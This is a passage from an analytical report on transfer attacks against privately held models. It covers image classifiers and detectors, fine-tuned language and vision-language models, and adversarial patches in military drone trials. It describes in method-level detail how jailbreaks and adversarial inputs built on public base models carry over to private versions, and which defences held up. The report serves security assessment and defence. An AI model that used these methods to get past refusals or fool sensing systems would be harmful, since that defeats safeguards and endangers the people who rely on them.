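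Secrecy helps such an agency if the attacker guesses wrong about how the model was trained. In the table of payoffs, a wrong guess leaves an undefended model about 23 points better off and a defended one about 6. However, an attacker who can show the classifier two pictures can avoid guessing by making one with each kind of surrogate.

The defender mixes defended and undefended models because undefended models are more accurate on clean pictures. On ImageNet, they got 24.22% of clean pictures wrong, compared with 28.34% for defended models. The VNI-FGSM attack added at least 10.62 percentage points to the undefended models' error and at most 8.07 to the defended models'. If only the accuracy lost to attacks mattered, the defender would always run a defended model, and revealing that choice would not hurt the defender.

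In the game, every picture is an attack. An agency might instead receive one altered picture among thousands, and then accuracy on clean pictures matters far more. If a is the fraction of pictures that are attacks and the attacker knows which model the agency runs, the error rate in percent is 28.34 + 8.07a for the defended model and 24.22 + 33.94a for the undefended one. The defended model makes fewer mistakes only if a is above about 16%. An agency may still prefer it when attacks are much rarer, since a mistake on a deliberately altered picture is likely to do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

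The only secret in this game is whether the target is defended, so the results don't show what an agency gains by hiding its model's parameters, training data or base model.

### Defended surrogates against ordinary targets

*Defense That Attacks*, published by Awad and colleagues in December 2025, reports a result that seems to contradict part of this. They took ordinary models of 36 architectures and trained an adversarial version of each with a perturbation budget of 2/255. They tested transfer using four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They made the adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, finds which pixels most affect the surrogate's output by adding up its gradients as the picture brightens from black to normal.

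| | Accuracy of ordinary targets under attack | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogates | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Both teams found that defended surrogates work much better than undefended ones against defended targets, but their results differ for undefended targets. Awad and colleagues found defended surrogates somewhat better there too, whereas Fenaux and colleagues found them far worse, with an average drop of at most 8.2 points on ImageNet, compared with 33.2 from undefended surrogates.

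The difference in attack budgets probably explains most of this. Fenaux and colleagues attacked with 4/255 on ImageNet, the budget that RobustBench uses to rank its defended models. A defended surrogate resists attacks within that budget, so the attacker finds few perturbations that fool even the surrogate. Awad and colleagues attacked with 16/255, eight times the budget of their adversarial training, and their defended models lost most of their resistance well below that. The defended DenseNet121, for example, correctly labelled 63.5% of clean pictures, 33.3% under a white-box attack at 2/255 and only 8.1% at 5/255. At 16/255 an attacker can change the features that such a surrogate relies on, and many other models rely on the same features.

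Slight adversarial training, which Springer and colleagues proposed for making better surrogates, offers some independent support. It hardens the surrogate against extremely small changes. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) tested such a surrogate on ImageNet against ten ordinary targets, with an attack budget of 4/255. Attacks made on it fooled the targets 49.74% of the time on average, compared with 17.81% for an ordinary surrogate. So a little hardening can make a surrogate much better against undefended targets, while hardening up to the attacker's full budget makes it worse. None of these studies varied both the training budget and the attack budget on the same set of models, which would test this explanation directly.

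Awad and colleagues explain their result by the image features each model relied on. On a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Models that recognise the animal by its parts would share weaknesses that models relying on texture might not have. A few pictures can only illustrate this explanation, but it fits the fragile-features account, in which adversarial training steers a model away from faint textures.

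They also warn that widespread adversarial training could supply attackers with better surrogates. Defended models are already easy to download, so an agency that hardens its own model adds little to that risk, particularly if it keeps the parameters private. The 13.16% figure is more concerning for the agency. The larger adversarially trained models in the collection label roughly 60 to 70% of clean pictures correctly, so attacks from defended surrogates removed most of their accuracy. Hardening a model at 2/255 offers little protection against an outsider who uses a defended surrogate and can make changes of 16/255. Changes of that size are often visible on close inspection, so they are most dangerous where no person examines the pictures.

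### Surrogates that stop training early

An outsider who trains her own surrogate also has to decide when to stop training. Models are usually trained until their error on held-out pictures stops falling. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) found that attacks transfer better when training stops well before then.

They trained five architectures on CIFAR-10, saved a copy of each surrogate after every pass through the data, and used these copies to attack fully trained targets. The perturbation budget was 0.05 of the pixel range, or about 13/255. The table shows the targets' accuracy under a multi-step gradient-sign attack using a ResNet18 surrogate.

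| Target | Attack from the fully trained surrogate | Attack from the best undertrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (trained separately) | 22.40% | 2.20% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.36% | 2.79% |
| DenseNet121 | 21.60% | 2.13% |
| GoogLeNet | 35.42% | 5.61% |

These results are for the best saved copy of the surrogate, and an attacker without access to the target cannot tell which copy that is. However, the best stopping point was almost the same for every target. In a test with two ResNet18 models, surrogates saved between the 20th and 40th of almost 90 training passes worked best against nearly every version of the target. An attacker can therefore choose when to stop training by attacking other models of her own.

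The gain was smaller on ImageNet. Attacks made with an undertrained ResNet18 cut GoogLeNet's accuracy to 18.33%, compared with 24.14% for attacks made with the fully trained version. With MobileNetV2 as the surrogate, undertraining made almost no difference.

Gubri and colleagues confirmed the effect with a smaller budget of 4/255. Stopping early raised the average success rate against ten targets from 56.06% to 70.16% on CIFAR-10, but only from 17.81% to 19.97% on ImageNet.

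### Flatness of the loss

Several researchers had proposed that stopping a surrogate's training early improves transfer because networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later, so a surrogate stopped early relies on features that more models share. Gubri and colleagues found evidence against this explanation using two altered training sets built by Ilyas and colleagues, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly fragile ones. The explanation predicts that transfer should keep improving as a surrogate learns more features from the fragile set, and should get steadily worse as a surrogate trains on the robust set. With both sets, transfer improved, peaked at about the same stage of training and then declined, just as it did for a surrogate trained on ordinary pictures.

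Transfer peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate. The usual schedule cuts the rate to a tenth of its value at set points, here after the 50th and 100th passes through the training data, and transfer was best between passes 51 and 55 for every target. When the team moved the cut, the peak moved with it, and when they never cut the learning rate, there was no peak.

Their explanation is the sharpness of the loss, which describes how much the loss can rise if the surrogate's parameters shift slightly:

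sharpness = max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e) − L(w)

Here w is the list of parameters, e is a shift in them and ρ is the largest shift allowed. This sharpness concerns changes to the parameters, unlike the flatness that many attack methods look for, which concerns small changes to the image. Sharpness fell abruptly at each cut in the learning rate, just as transfer peaked, then rose slowly through the rest of training while transfer declined. Gubri and colleagues suggest that the parameters move into a deep, narrow minimum of the loss, where the model fits its training data very precisely and has less in common with other models.

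A coincidence in timing could have another cause, so they also trained surrogates with methods that reduce sharpness on purpose. The main one, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), takes two gradients at each step. It first shifts the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original parameters:

e = ρ · g/‖g‖, where g = ∇L(w)

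w ← w − α · ∇L(w + e)

The learning rate is α. The second gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training. SAM originally used a ρ of 0.05 to get more accurate models, but Gubri and colleagues found that 0.3 gave the best surrogates.

| How the surrogate was trained | Success rate, CIFAR-10 | Success rate, ImageNet | Training cost compared with ordinary training (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) |
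|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to the end | 56.06% | 17.81% | 1 / 1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 70.16% | 19.97% | 0.36 / 0.77 |
| Slight adversarial training | 62.45% | 49.74% | 8 / 4 |
| SAM with ρ = 0.3 | 85.50% | 48.75% | 2 / 2 |

The improvement from SAM doesn't come from better accuracy, since on ImageNet a smaller network that the team trained with ρ = 0.3 was about two points less accurate on clean pictures than the ordinary version. A stronger penalty on large parameters, another common restraint on models, made the surrogate worse. These results are good evidence that flat surrogates transfer better, though SAM may change a network in ways other than flatness.

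Flat surrogates also improve stronger attacks. When the attack randomly resized the image at each step, its average success rate on ImageNet rose from 47.0% with an ordinary surrogate to 72.5% with one trained with SAM.

Success rates differ widely between target architectures, which the averages don't show. In the first version of their paper, Gubri and colleagues reported results separately for each ImageNet target, using ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate. An early form of the method raised success from 44.5% to 85.7% against a separately trained ResNet-50, but only from 1.8% to 4.0% against a vision transformer. Slight adversarial training of the surrogate worked better against the transformer, reaching 17.4%. Matching the target's architecture therefore still helps, even with a flat surrogate.

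Another way to improve a surrogate is to train it to imitate several other models, a method called knowledge distillation. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) trained a small network to reproduce the outputs of two larger ones on CIFAR-10. PGD examples made on the small network fooled a GoogLeNet target 95% of the time, compared with 96% for examples made on both larger networks together. Making 10,000 examples took 33 seconds instead of 200. The changes to the images were large enough that even one of the larger networks alone reached 91%, so the test shows that distillation saves time but shows little about transfer. The test also used only one target.

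Given these results, old estimates of transfer are a poor guide to what an outsider can achieve now. A tester who uses a single, fully trained public model as the surrogate could underestimate the success rate by a factor of two or more, and an attacker needs only extra computing to reach the higher rate.

### Defences against attacks from public models

Adversarial training makes a model less accurate on clean pictures because it prepares the model for an attacker who has its parameters. An agency that keeps its model's parameters private might accept weaker protection in exchange for better accuracy. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed a defence for this situation in *PubDef*. They assume the attacker can download any public model for the same task and send altered pictures to the target, but cannot train her own model or learn from repeated queries.

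Ordinary adversarial training computes adversarial examples on the model being trained. PubDef computes them in advance on a few public models, then trains the target on those examples and on clean images. This prepares the target for the changes an outsider would make using a public surrogate. Because PubDef computes the examples only once, its training takes about half as long as 50 passes of adversarial training.

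Training on all the public models would take a lot of computation, so Sitawarin and colleagues grouped them by training method and took one model from each group. For CIFAR-10 the groups were ordinary training, adversarial training with a cap on the change to each pixel, adversarial training with a cap on the overall length of the change, and training to withstand corruption such as noise or blur. For the larger datasets they left out the group with a length cap, because few such models were public. Leaving out the length-cap model lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption model lowered it by 31.7. Training on all 24 public models instead of four raised it by only about one point.

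The researchers then attacked the defended model with adversarial examples generated on 24 public models using 11 methods, 264 combinations in all, and reported its accuracy under the most successful of them.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarial training of the same architecture | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
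| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef was better than adversarial training on both measures. It also remained robust to surrogates and attack methods that were not used in its training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the worst of these was 1.7 points lower than under the attacks used in training, and on ImageNet it was 7.6 points lower. Half of the 24 public models were hardened, so the test avoids the weakness that Fenaux and colleagues found in earlier evaluations.

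Sitawarin and colleagues also considered a defender who secretly switches between models. They trained four CIFAR-10 models, each against one public surrogate, and calculated that the best random mixture would keep 73.0% accuracy on average. A single model trained against all four surrogates kept more than 90% against each. A defender who can train her own model is therefore better off training it against all the surrogates than hiding which of several models she runs.

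PubDef's protection depends heavily on secrecy. If its parameters leak, a white-box PGD attack reduces its accuracy to 0%, whereas an adversarially trained model retains some resistance. Even without a leak, an attack using 1,000 queries reduced PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. Adding random noise to each input raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, slightly above adversarial training with the same noise, but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures to 88.9%. An agency whose many users could all send queries would need a measure like this.

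Independent tests of PubDef are hard to find, so its figures come mainly from its designers' evaluation. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train her own surrogate and perhaps get past the defence, and Gubri and colleagues show that such a surrogate can be much stronger than an ordinary public model. Fenaux and colleagues' matching rule suggests a more direct attack, in which the attacker trains a PubDef model from the same public models and uses it as her surrogate. The method and its code are public, so an agency considering PubDef should run that attack on its own model first.

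The defence also needs public models that do the same task. Many exist for classifying everyday photographs, but an agency that classifies radar images of vehicles may find few or none. Its opponent would then have to train a surrogate, which is the case PubDef excludes.

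## Experiments on private models built from public ones

If an agency finds no public model for its task, as may happen with radar images of vehicles, it can take a public model trained on everyday photographs and fine-tune it on its own pictures. The outsider can download the same public model.

Fine-tuning begins with a copy of the base model's parameters. The lightest form keeps these parameters fixed and trains only a new last layer, which turns the base's internal description of a picture into the agency's labels. ResNet-50, for example, has about 23 million parameters below its last layer, and a new last layer for ten labels adds about 20,000, so more than 99.9% of the private model's parameters would be public. An owner who retrains every parameter usually does so briefly and in small steps, to keep what the base has learned, and many parameters barely change. The private model therefore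 starts with the base's fragile features and may keep those that help with the new task.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that adversarial examples transferred better between networks linked by fine-tuning than between networks trained independently. *Headless Horseman* (2020) described an attack that fooled fine-tuned models without using their training images or labels. Secret labels made attacks erratic in Richards and colleagues' experiments, but an agency would lose that protection against an attack that needs no labels.

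### An attack that uses only the base

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with 21 families of public image model that differed in architecture, pretraining images and pretraining method. All had learned from unlabelled images, through tasks such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph or putting shuffled pieces back in order. The team fine-tuned them on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of pets sorted by breed, and photographs of flowers sorted by species. They did this in four ways, adding either one or three new final layers and retraining either the whole model or only those layers. This produced 352 models.

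Each model served in turn as the target, with the other models from the same base as its surrogates. One surrogate might share the target's fine-tuning pictures but differ in how much of it the team had retrained, while another might differ only in the number of added layers. With 15 surrogates per target, there are about 5,300 pairs of models, and repeating the tests with different attacks brings the total to about 20,000 comparisons.

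The team also tested an attacker who has only the base model. This model turns a picture into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. The attacker runs PGD without a label to push the picture away from. Each step instead changes the pixels so that the picture's list points in a direction as different as possible from the clean picture's list. A private model that still uses most of the base model's parameters will probably produce a distorted list too. Its final layers were trained on normal lists, so they are likely to give a wrong label.

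Suppose the list has only two numbers. The base gives (4, 1) for a clean photograph of a lorry, and the attacker alters the photograph until the base gives (−1, 3), which is almost perpendicular to (4, 1). One agency's last layer scores "lorry" as the first number minus half the second, so the score falls from 3.5 to −2.5. Another agency uses the same base to flag vehicles of any kind. Its last layer adds 0.6 times the first number to 0.1 times the second, so its score falls from 2.5 to −0.3. The altered photograph fools both, although the attacker knew nothing about either last layer. The attack would have failed against a last layer that used only the second number, which rose from 1 to 3.

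The base-only attack did nearly as much damage as a white-box attack on the private model, and more than almost all the attacks from fine-tuned surrogates. It worked regardless of which pictures the owner had used for fine-tuning and how much of the model the owner had retrained. It also did much better than Square, a query attack that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. This comparison is weak evidence because Arakelyan and colleagues allowed Square only 10 queries per picture, while they say query attacks usually use 1,000 to 100,000.

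The transfer rates, averaged for each base, ranged from 48% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and from 64% to 99% on CIFAR-100, but only from 25% to 50% on the flowers and from 44% to 50% on the pets. These rates count every wrong answer, including those the target would have given without an attack. The highest rates came from bases trained to recolour grey photographs, an early method that tends to produce weak models. Random guessing would get 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 99% of CIFAR-100 pictures wrong, so some targets built from these bases may have been poor classifiers even without an attack.

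### What knowledge of the fine-tuning adds

An attacker with a fine-tuned surrogate gained most from knowing how much of the model the owner had retrained, and next most from knowing the images used for fine-tuning. Knowing the number of added layers hardly helped. When the owner had trained only the final layers, attacks from surrogates were nearly as effective as white-box attacks. When the owner had retrained everything, those attacks were much weaker, and anything else the attacker knew made almost no difference.

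An attacker with only the base model could beat one who also knows part of the fine-tuning recipe, probably because fine-tuning a surrogate moves it away from the base in its own direction, so that an attack on it fits its particular labels. Every private model built on the base starts from it, so the base may be closer to each of them than they are to one another.

Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that having the base model's parameters is as useful to an attacker as knowing everything about the fine-tuning. They tested this on one base by training each model twice with the same recipe except for the batch size, then using one copy as the target and the other as the surrogate. On average, attacks from the base alone transferred at least as well as attacks from the matching copy. But the matching copy had started from the same base, so the test shows that the recipe adds little for an attacker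 who already has the base. They did not test an attacker with the wrong base, because every surrogate came from the target's own base.

The base-only attack also changed the private model's outputs more than white-box attacks did. This makes it more disruptive, but Arakelyan and colleagues point out that such large changes can make altered pictures easier to detect. An owner who monitors the model's confidence, for example, might notice the attack more easily.

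### How much of the model the owner retrains

Many owners now adapt a large model without changing its original parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the best-known method. It keeps a layer's grid of parameters W fixed and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are long, thin grids with few numbers. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it has 589,824 parameters. A correction of rank 8, where B has eight columns and A has eight rows, has 12,288, or about 2% as many. Another method, AdaptFormer, also keeps the base fixed and attaches small trainable modules to it.

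Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, compared both methods with full fine-tuning. They adapted three public vision transformers to ten image datasets and made adversarial examples using only the public base models, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. Their attack also distorts the internal representation, but first looks for the layers that are easiest to disrupt. They compared it with an older attack that disrupts one fixed layer and another that adds the same pattern to every image. The table gives the share of attacked images that the private models misclassified, averaged over all base models and datasets.

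| Attack made on the base | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern for every picture | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |
| Disrupts one fixed layer | 82.5% | 85.8% | 92.5% |
| Disrupts the most vulnerable layers | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |

Full fine-tuning protected better than the other two methods against all three attacks, but its advantage shrank to about two points against the strongest attack. Zheng and colleagues tuned each attack's settings and reported the best result. An outsider who cannot query the target can't tune the settings this way and would probably have somewhat less success.

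The results differed sharply from the averages when the base model was DINO and the task was reading house numbers. The strongest attack made fully fine-tuned models wrong on 37% of pictures, compared with 78% for LoRA and 90% for AdaptFormer. House numbers look very different from the photographs DINO learned from, so full fine-tuning may have had to change it more. An agency with unusual images can't count on the same benefit, because with the other two base models, error rates on house numbers stayed above 84% even after full fine-tuning.

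The weakness also carries over to tasks other than classification. Zheng and colleagues attacked an object detector built on a public base, altering only part of each picture, and its standard accuracy score fell from 51.5 to 35.6. For a model that outlines every object in a scene, the score fell from 48.1 to 15.5. An agency that looks for vehicles in overhead pictures would probably use models of this kind. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that models that caption pictures or answer questions about them also inherit the weakness. In its tests, models for different tasks often made the same mistake on a given altered picture, such as detecting a person who wasn't there. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) extends the finding to models that read EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Many private systems can be built on one public base, so a weakness in the base puts all of them at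 risk.

### Language models

An agency can also fine-tune a public language model, as Scale AI did for Defense Llama. Researchers usually study jailbreaks on such models, which are inputs written to make a model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks made on a public language model also work on private versions of it. The team fine-tuned eight public models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five collections of general instructions, programming tasks or mathematics problems. The private versions still refused nearly all harmful requests when the team asked them directly.

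A standard attack succeeded 49.8% of the time on average when the team used the private model's parameters, and 21.9% of the time when it used only the public base model. An attack the team designed for this situation succeeded 75.9% of the time using only the base. Testing with a standard attack can therefore greatly understate the risk. The results don't show that an outsider does better than a thief who has the parameters, because the thief could design a stronger attack too. The success rates are conservative because they are the share of all attempts that jailbroke both the base and the private model.

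Outsiders can also sometimes predict which attacks will transfer before trying them. Using only the public base model, Tan and colleagues predicted with about 75% accuracy which jailbreaks would work on a private version of one Llama 2 model that they had held out of the analysis.

Tan and colleagues repeated the test on models that an owner had adapted or compressed in other ways. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. The table averages their results over the eight base models, all fine-tuned on the same general instructions.

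| What the owner did | Success rate of the new attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning, 16 bits per parameter | 75.1% |
| The same, quantised to 8 bits | 76.3% |
| The same, quantised to 4 bits | 73.5% |
| LoRA | 77.0% |
| Further training on human preferences | 66.9% |

Each average comes from 800 attempts, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. Quantisation and LoRA made no clear difference, while training on human preferences lowered the success rate by about eight points. Developers use that training partly to teach refusal, so it might protect less against an attack that only aims for a wrong answer.

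Tan and colleagues fine-tuned lightly, with one pass through the training examples and a low learning rate, but they report that results stayed stable when they varied both. They also tested two models with 70 billion parameters and found success rates between 52% and 64%. They adapted these only with LoRA because of the cost, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning at that size might give different results. None of these studies tested a private model trained by knowledge distillation from a public one. Such a model doesn't necessarily start from the public model's parameters, so it may inherit fewer of its weaknesses.

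### Models that read both pictures and text

Vision-language models contain a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, a small projector, which passes those numbers on, and a language model, which writes the answer. The owner can retrain any of these parts. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made jailbreak images on two sizes of a public model, Qwen2-VL, and tested them on versions that they had fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. They used ordinary PGD images with four budgets, and a stronger attack designed to survive the changes from fine-tuning. The table gives the success rates, shown for the ordinary images as a range over the four budgets.

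| Parts the owner retrained | Ordinary images, smaller model | Ordinary images, larger model | Stronger attack, smaller model | Stronger attack, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the public base) | 80–95% | 85–99% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Language model | 27–52% | 41–71% | 98.9% | 93.1% |
| Language model and projector | 24–47% | 43–65% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| Language model and vision encoder | 0% | 0% | 96.7% | 89.2% |
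| Everything | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

Ordinary adversarial images failed completely once the owner had retrained the vision encoder, even with no limit on the changes to the picture. The stronger attack still succeeded at least 86.5% of the time, so the private model had kept weaknesses that the ordinary images didn't exploit. An owner who tested only with ordinary images would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed the weakness.

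Base-only attacks succeeded far more often on fully fine-tuned image classifiers than the ordinary jailbreak images did here, probably largely because the attacks had different aims. Zheng and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, whereas a jailbreak image, like a targeted attack, has to produce a particular kind of answer. Distorting a model's internal representation is enough to cause a wrong label, but it will more often produce a refusal or nonsense than the answer the attacker wants.

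The stronger attack also had advantages that an outsider may lack. It had no perturbation budget, so the image didn't need to resemble an ordinary photograph, and the attacker wrote part of the accompanying text. Someone who can only place a picture where an agency will photograph it controls neither the final image nor the text. Wang and colleagues also tested the image without the attacker's text, giving the fully retrained larger model only the image and the opening of a passage to continue. The share of continuations that an automatic checker rated as toxic rose from 15% to 58%.

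Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe without an attack. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language part of the larger model on general-purpose data, it answered 45% of harmful requests, while the public base model answered 0.4%. A tester who ignored this would attribute to the attack answers that the private model gives without one.

### Hiding the name of the base

If the public base model is such a good surrogate, an agency might gain by keeping secret which one it used. Tan and colleagues tested attackers who use the wrong public model. The right base usually gave the best results, but their new attack often succeeded more than 60% of the time when it was developed on an unrelated model. Success varied greatly with the choice of wrong model, and averaged only about 37% with the larger Llama 2 model.

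Secrecy helped far more against an older attack that the team made using two public models together, including the smaller Llama 2. It succeeded 40.2% of the time on private versions of that model, but only 0.6% on private versions of the larger Llama 2. Wang and colleagues also found that their images transferred poorly from Qwen2-VL to the next generation, Qwen2.5-VL. An attacker who knows only the model family may therefore do badly, but she could download each version and make a separate input on each.

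Attacks on image models may transfer even when the attacker's surrogate has a different architecture from the target. *As Firm As Their Foundations* reports substantial transfer from surrogates whose vision encoder had a different design from the target's. Against two models that outline objects, attacks made on a surrogate with a different design did more damage than attacks made on one with the same design.

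### Defences and what they cost

One option is to start from a base that has already been adversarially trained. Zheng and colleagues took a model trained this way on ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255, and fine-tuned it on their own tasks without further adversarial training. Their strongest attack made fully fine-tuned models misclassify fewer than 30% of pictures and LoRA models fewer than 45%, compared with more than 90% for models built from ordinary bases. LoRA models were again easier to fool, by almost 10 points, although both kinds were about equally accurate on clean pictures. However, robust bases are usually less accurate themselves, as Sitawarin and colleagues' ImageNet figures showed.

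An owner can also start from an ordinary base model and train adversarially during fine-tuning, using examples made on that base. Zheng and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 for training and 10/255 for attacks. They compared training on their own examples, which perturb each picture differently, with training on a single pattern added to every picture.

| Base | Training examples | Accuracy under the strongest attack | Accuracy on clean pictures |
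|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg (learned from labels) | Different for each picture | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| AugReg | One pattern | 26.3% | 97.7% |
| DINO (learned without labels) | Different for each picture | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| DINO | One pattern | 24.4% | 98.3% |
| MAE (learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures) | Different for each picture | 94.5% | 96.4% |
| MAE | One pattern | 96.3% | 96.5% |

Protection against the strongest attack lowered clean accuracy by seven to nine points for AugReg and DINO, but by almost nothing for MAE. These models faced the same kind of attack they had trained on. An attacker could instead repeat the hardening on her own copy of the base model and use the result as a surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues' results suggest that this would work better against a defended target. An owner should test this attack before relying on the figures.

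Retraining more of the model reduces accuracy less but is a less reliable defense. Full fine-tuning weakened attacks from fine-tuned surrogates in Arakelyan and colleagues' study and stopped ordinary jailbreak images in Wang and colleagues' study, but in both cases another attack succeeded. Full fine-tuning also takes more computing and storage than LoRA, so many owners avoid it.

Existing defences for language models did little against Tan and colleagues' new attack. Across four base models, the attack succeeded 75.4% of the time, both with no defence and with a filter for unnatural-looking text. The best existing defence, which alters the model's internal representations to suppress unsafe behaviour, lowered the rate to 58.8%.

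The team proposed a defence that lowered it to 25.2%, with no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Before fine-tuning, the owner secretly reorders and rescales the base model's parameters without changing its outputs. An attacker who guessed the secret arrangement at random did only a little better, reaching 29.9% with the best of ten guesses, averaged over three base models.

This result needs independent confirmation because the reason for it is unclear. The rearranged copy gives the same outputs as the public base, so a jailbreak that works on the base will work equally well on the copy until fine-tuning begins. Reordering alone shouldn't change the course of fine-tuning either, so the protection would have to come from the rescaling, which changes how far each training step moves the model. If so, an owner might get a similar benefit by fine-tuning in some other way that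 moves the model further from its base.

*Headless Horseman* advises against using public pretrained networks for sensitive applications without adequate precautions. An agency that trained from scratch would avoid inheriting a public network's weaknesses, but with few labelled pictures it would probably get a weaker model. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* found that fine-tuning from a public network made models more robust to white-box attacks, so an agency that trained from scratch could be worse off if its parameters leaked. The paper also raises the possibility that an attacker could publish a pretrained network, wait for others to build on it, and then attack their models with examples made on her own copy.

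## Field trials and expert assessments for military sensing

In the laboratory experiments, the altered picture reached the model exactly as the attacker had made it. An outsider who wants to fool a military camera or radar usually can't do this without first breaking into the network that carries the images. Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2022 report for RAND that someone with that access could do worse things than change pixels. Without it, the attacker can alter only the scene in front of the sensor, for example by fixing a printed pattern to a vehicle. The attack then has to work despite the effects of printing, distance, weather and viewing angle, and it has to fool the target model as well as the surrogate model used to design it.

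### RAND's drone trial

Zhang and colleagues imagined US forces using software to search for a valuable enemy vehicle. To test the camera part of the search, they drove a Jeep around a remote high-desert property with some buildings and dense vegetation while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They filmed it with and without adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that cause a model to make mistakes when placed in the scene, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the rest of the picture. The team attached patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

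They then ran the video through three object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object and label it. All three used the Faster R-CNN architecture, but the team trained one on xView, one on Cars Overhead with Context (a public collection of overhead pictures of cars), and one on RAND's own drone footage of a Humvee in the desert. None of the detectors had a label for a Jeep, and the xView detector often labelled the Jeep a building. Even so, without patches all three located it in most frames.

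When the team digitally added the patches to images, detection fell to nearly zero for all three detectors. The printed patches were much less effective. At 100 feet, they made the Humvee and xView detectors mark the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height they stopped working, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues give no detection rates for the printed patches, so it is unclear how often they worked even at low altitude.

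The team computed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors. The trial therefore measures how much of a white-box attack's effect remains in the field, not how well the attack transfers. An outsider with only a surrogate model would normally start from a weaker attack, so the trial's results are roughly an upper limit on what an outsider could have achieved with the same method and camera.

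A transfer test would have taken little extra work. The three detectors shared an architecture but were trained on different data, so the team could have tried each digital patch on the other two detectors. This would have resembled an attack by an outsider who had correctly guessed the design of an agency's detector but lacked its training data. The published video frames can't replace this test because they show two patches together, each made for a different detector, so any transferred effect is mixed with the direct effect.

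### How high a patch works

Zhang and colleagues infer from the 100-foot limit that hiding something from a distant aircraft would take patches at least as large as football fields, which would suit only targets that rarely move. That is true for a fixed camera, but an aircraft at 25,000 feet needs a long lens to show a vehicle at all, and the lens enlarges a patch on the vehicle's roof by the same factor. The number of pixels the vehicle covers, which Zhang and colleagues don't report, is probably a better guide to when a patch stops working. Consistent with this, they recommend that the Department of Defense use a detector that recognises targets at the smallest possible size in the image, where a pattern blurs soonest.

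Another trial, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), found effects at greater heights. Woo and Lee took YOLOv3, a widely used detector pretrained on everyday photographs, and fine-tuned it on the Cars Overhead with Context dataset. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. They compared a patch on the car's roof with strips on the ground around the car, first by pasting them into pictures. The table gives the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards correct box placement and labels. A random patch has the same size and position as the optimised one but an arbitrary pattern.

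| Where the patch was | Score with an optimised patch | Score with a random patch |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Strips around the car | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Strips on two sides only | 10.9 | 39.7 |

Without any patch the score was 56.2. The optimised pattern on the roof lowered it by 50 points and a random one by about 36, so much of the drop came from covering the car. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern. Their other measure, the detector's confidence that an object is present, supports that explanation better, since it fell by 73% with the optimised roof patch and by 29% with the random one.

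In the field test, the experimenters filmed real cars with printed patches from a ten-storey building (about 40 metres, or 130 feet) and from a drone at about 60 metres (200 feet). From the building, a patch on the roof cut the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its usual level. From the drone, confidence fell to 21% in one test in the shade, but only to 51% and 75% in two tests in the sun. The patches still worked at twice RAND's limit, but inconsistently. Woo and Lee cite an earlier work for these results, so the recordings may be older than their paper.

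The digital test also ranked the attacks in the wrong order. Strips around the car lowered the detector's confidence most when the team pasted them into pictures, but in the field, confidence with the strips was 43% and 75% of its usual level, well above the figures for the roof patch. An agency that tested its detector only with digital patches could prepare for the wrong attack.

A patch can lower a detector's confidence without hiding the vehicle. Suppose a detector reports only objects with a confidence above 0.5, and a car normally scores 0.9. A patch that cuts the score to a quarter of its normal value (0.225) hides the car, but one that cuts it to three quarters (0.675) does not.

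### From one detector to another

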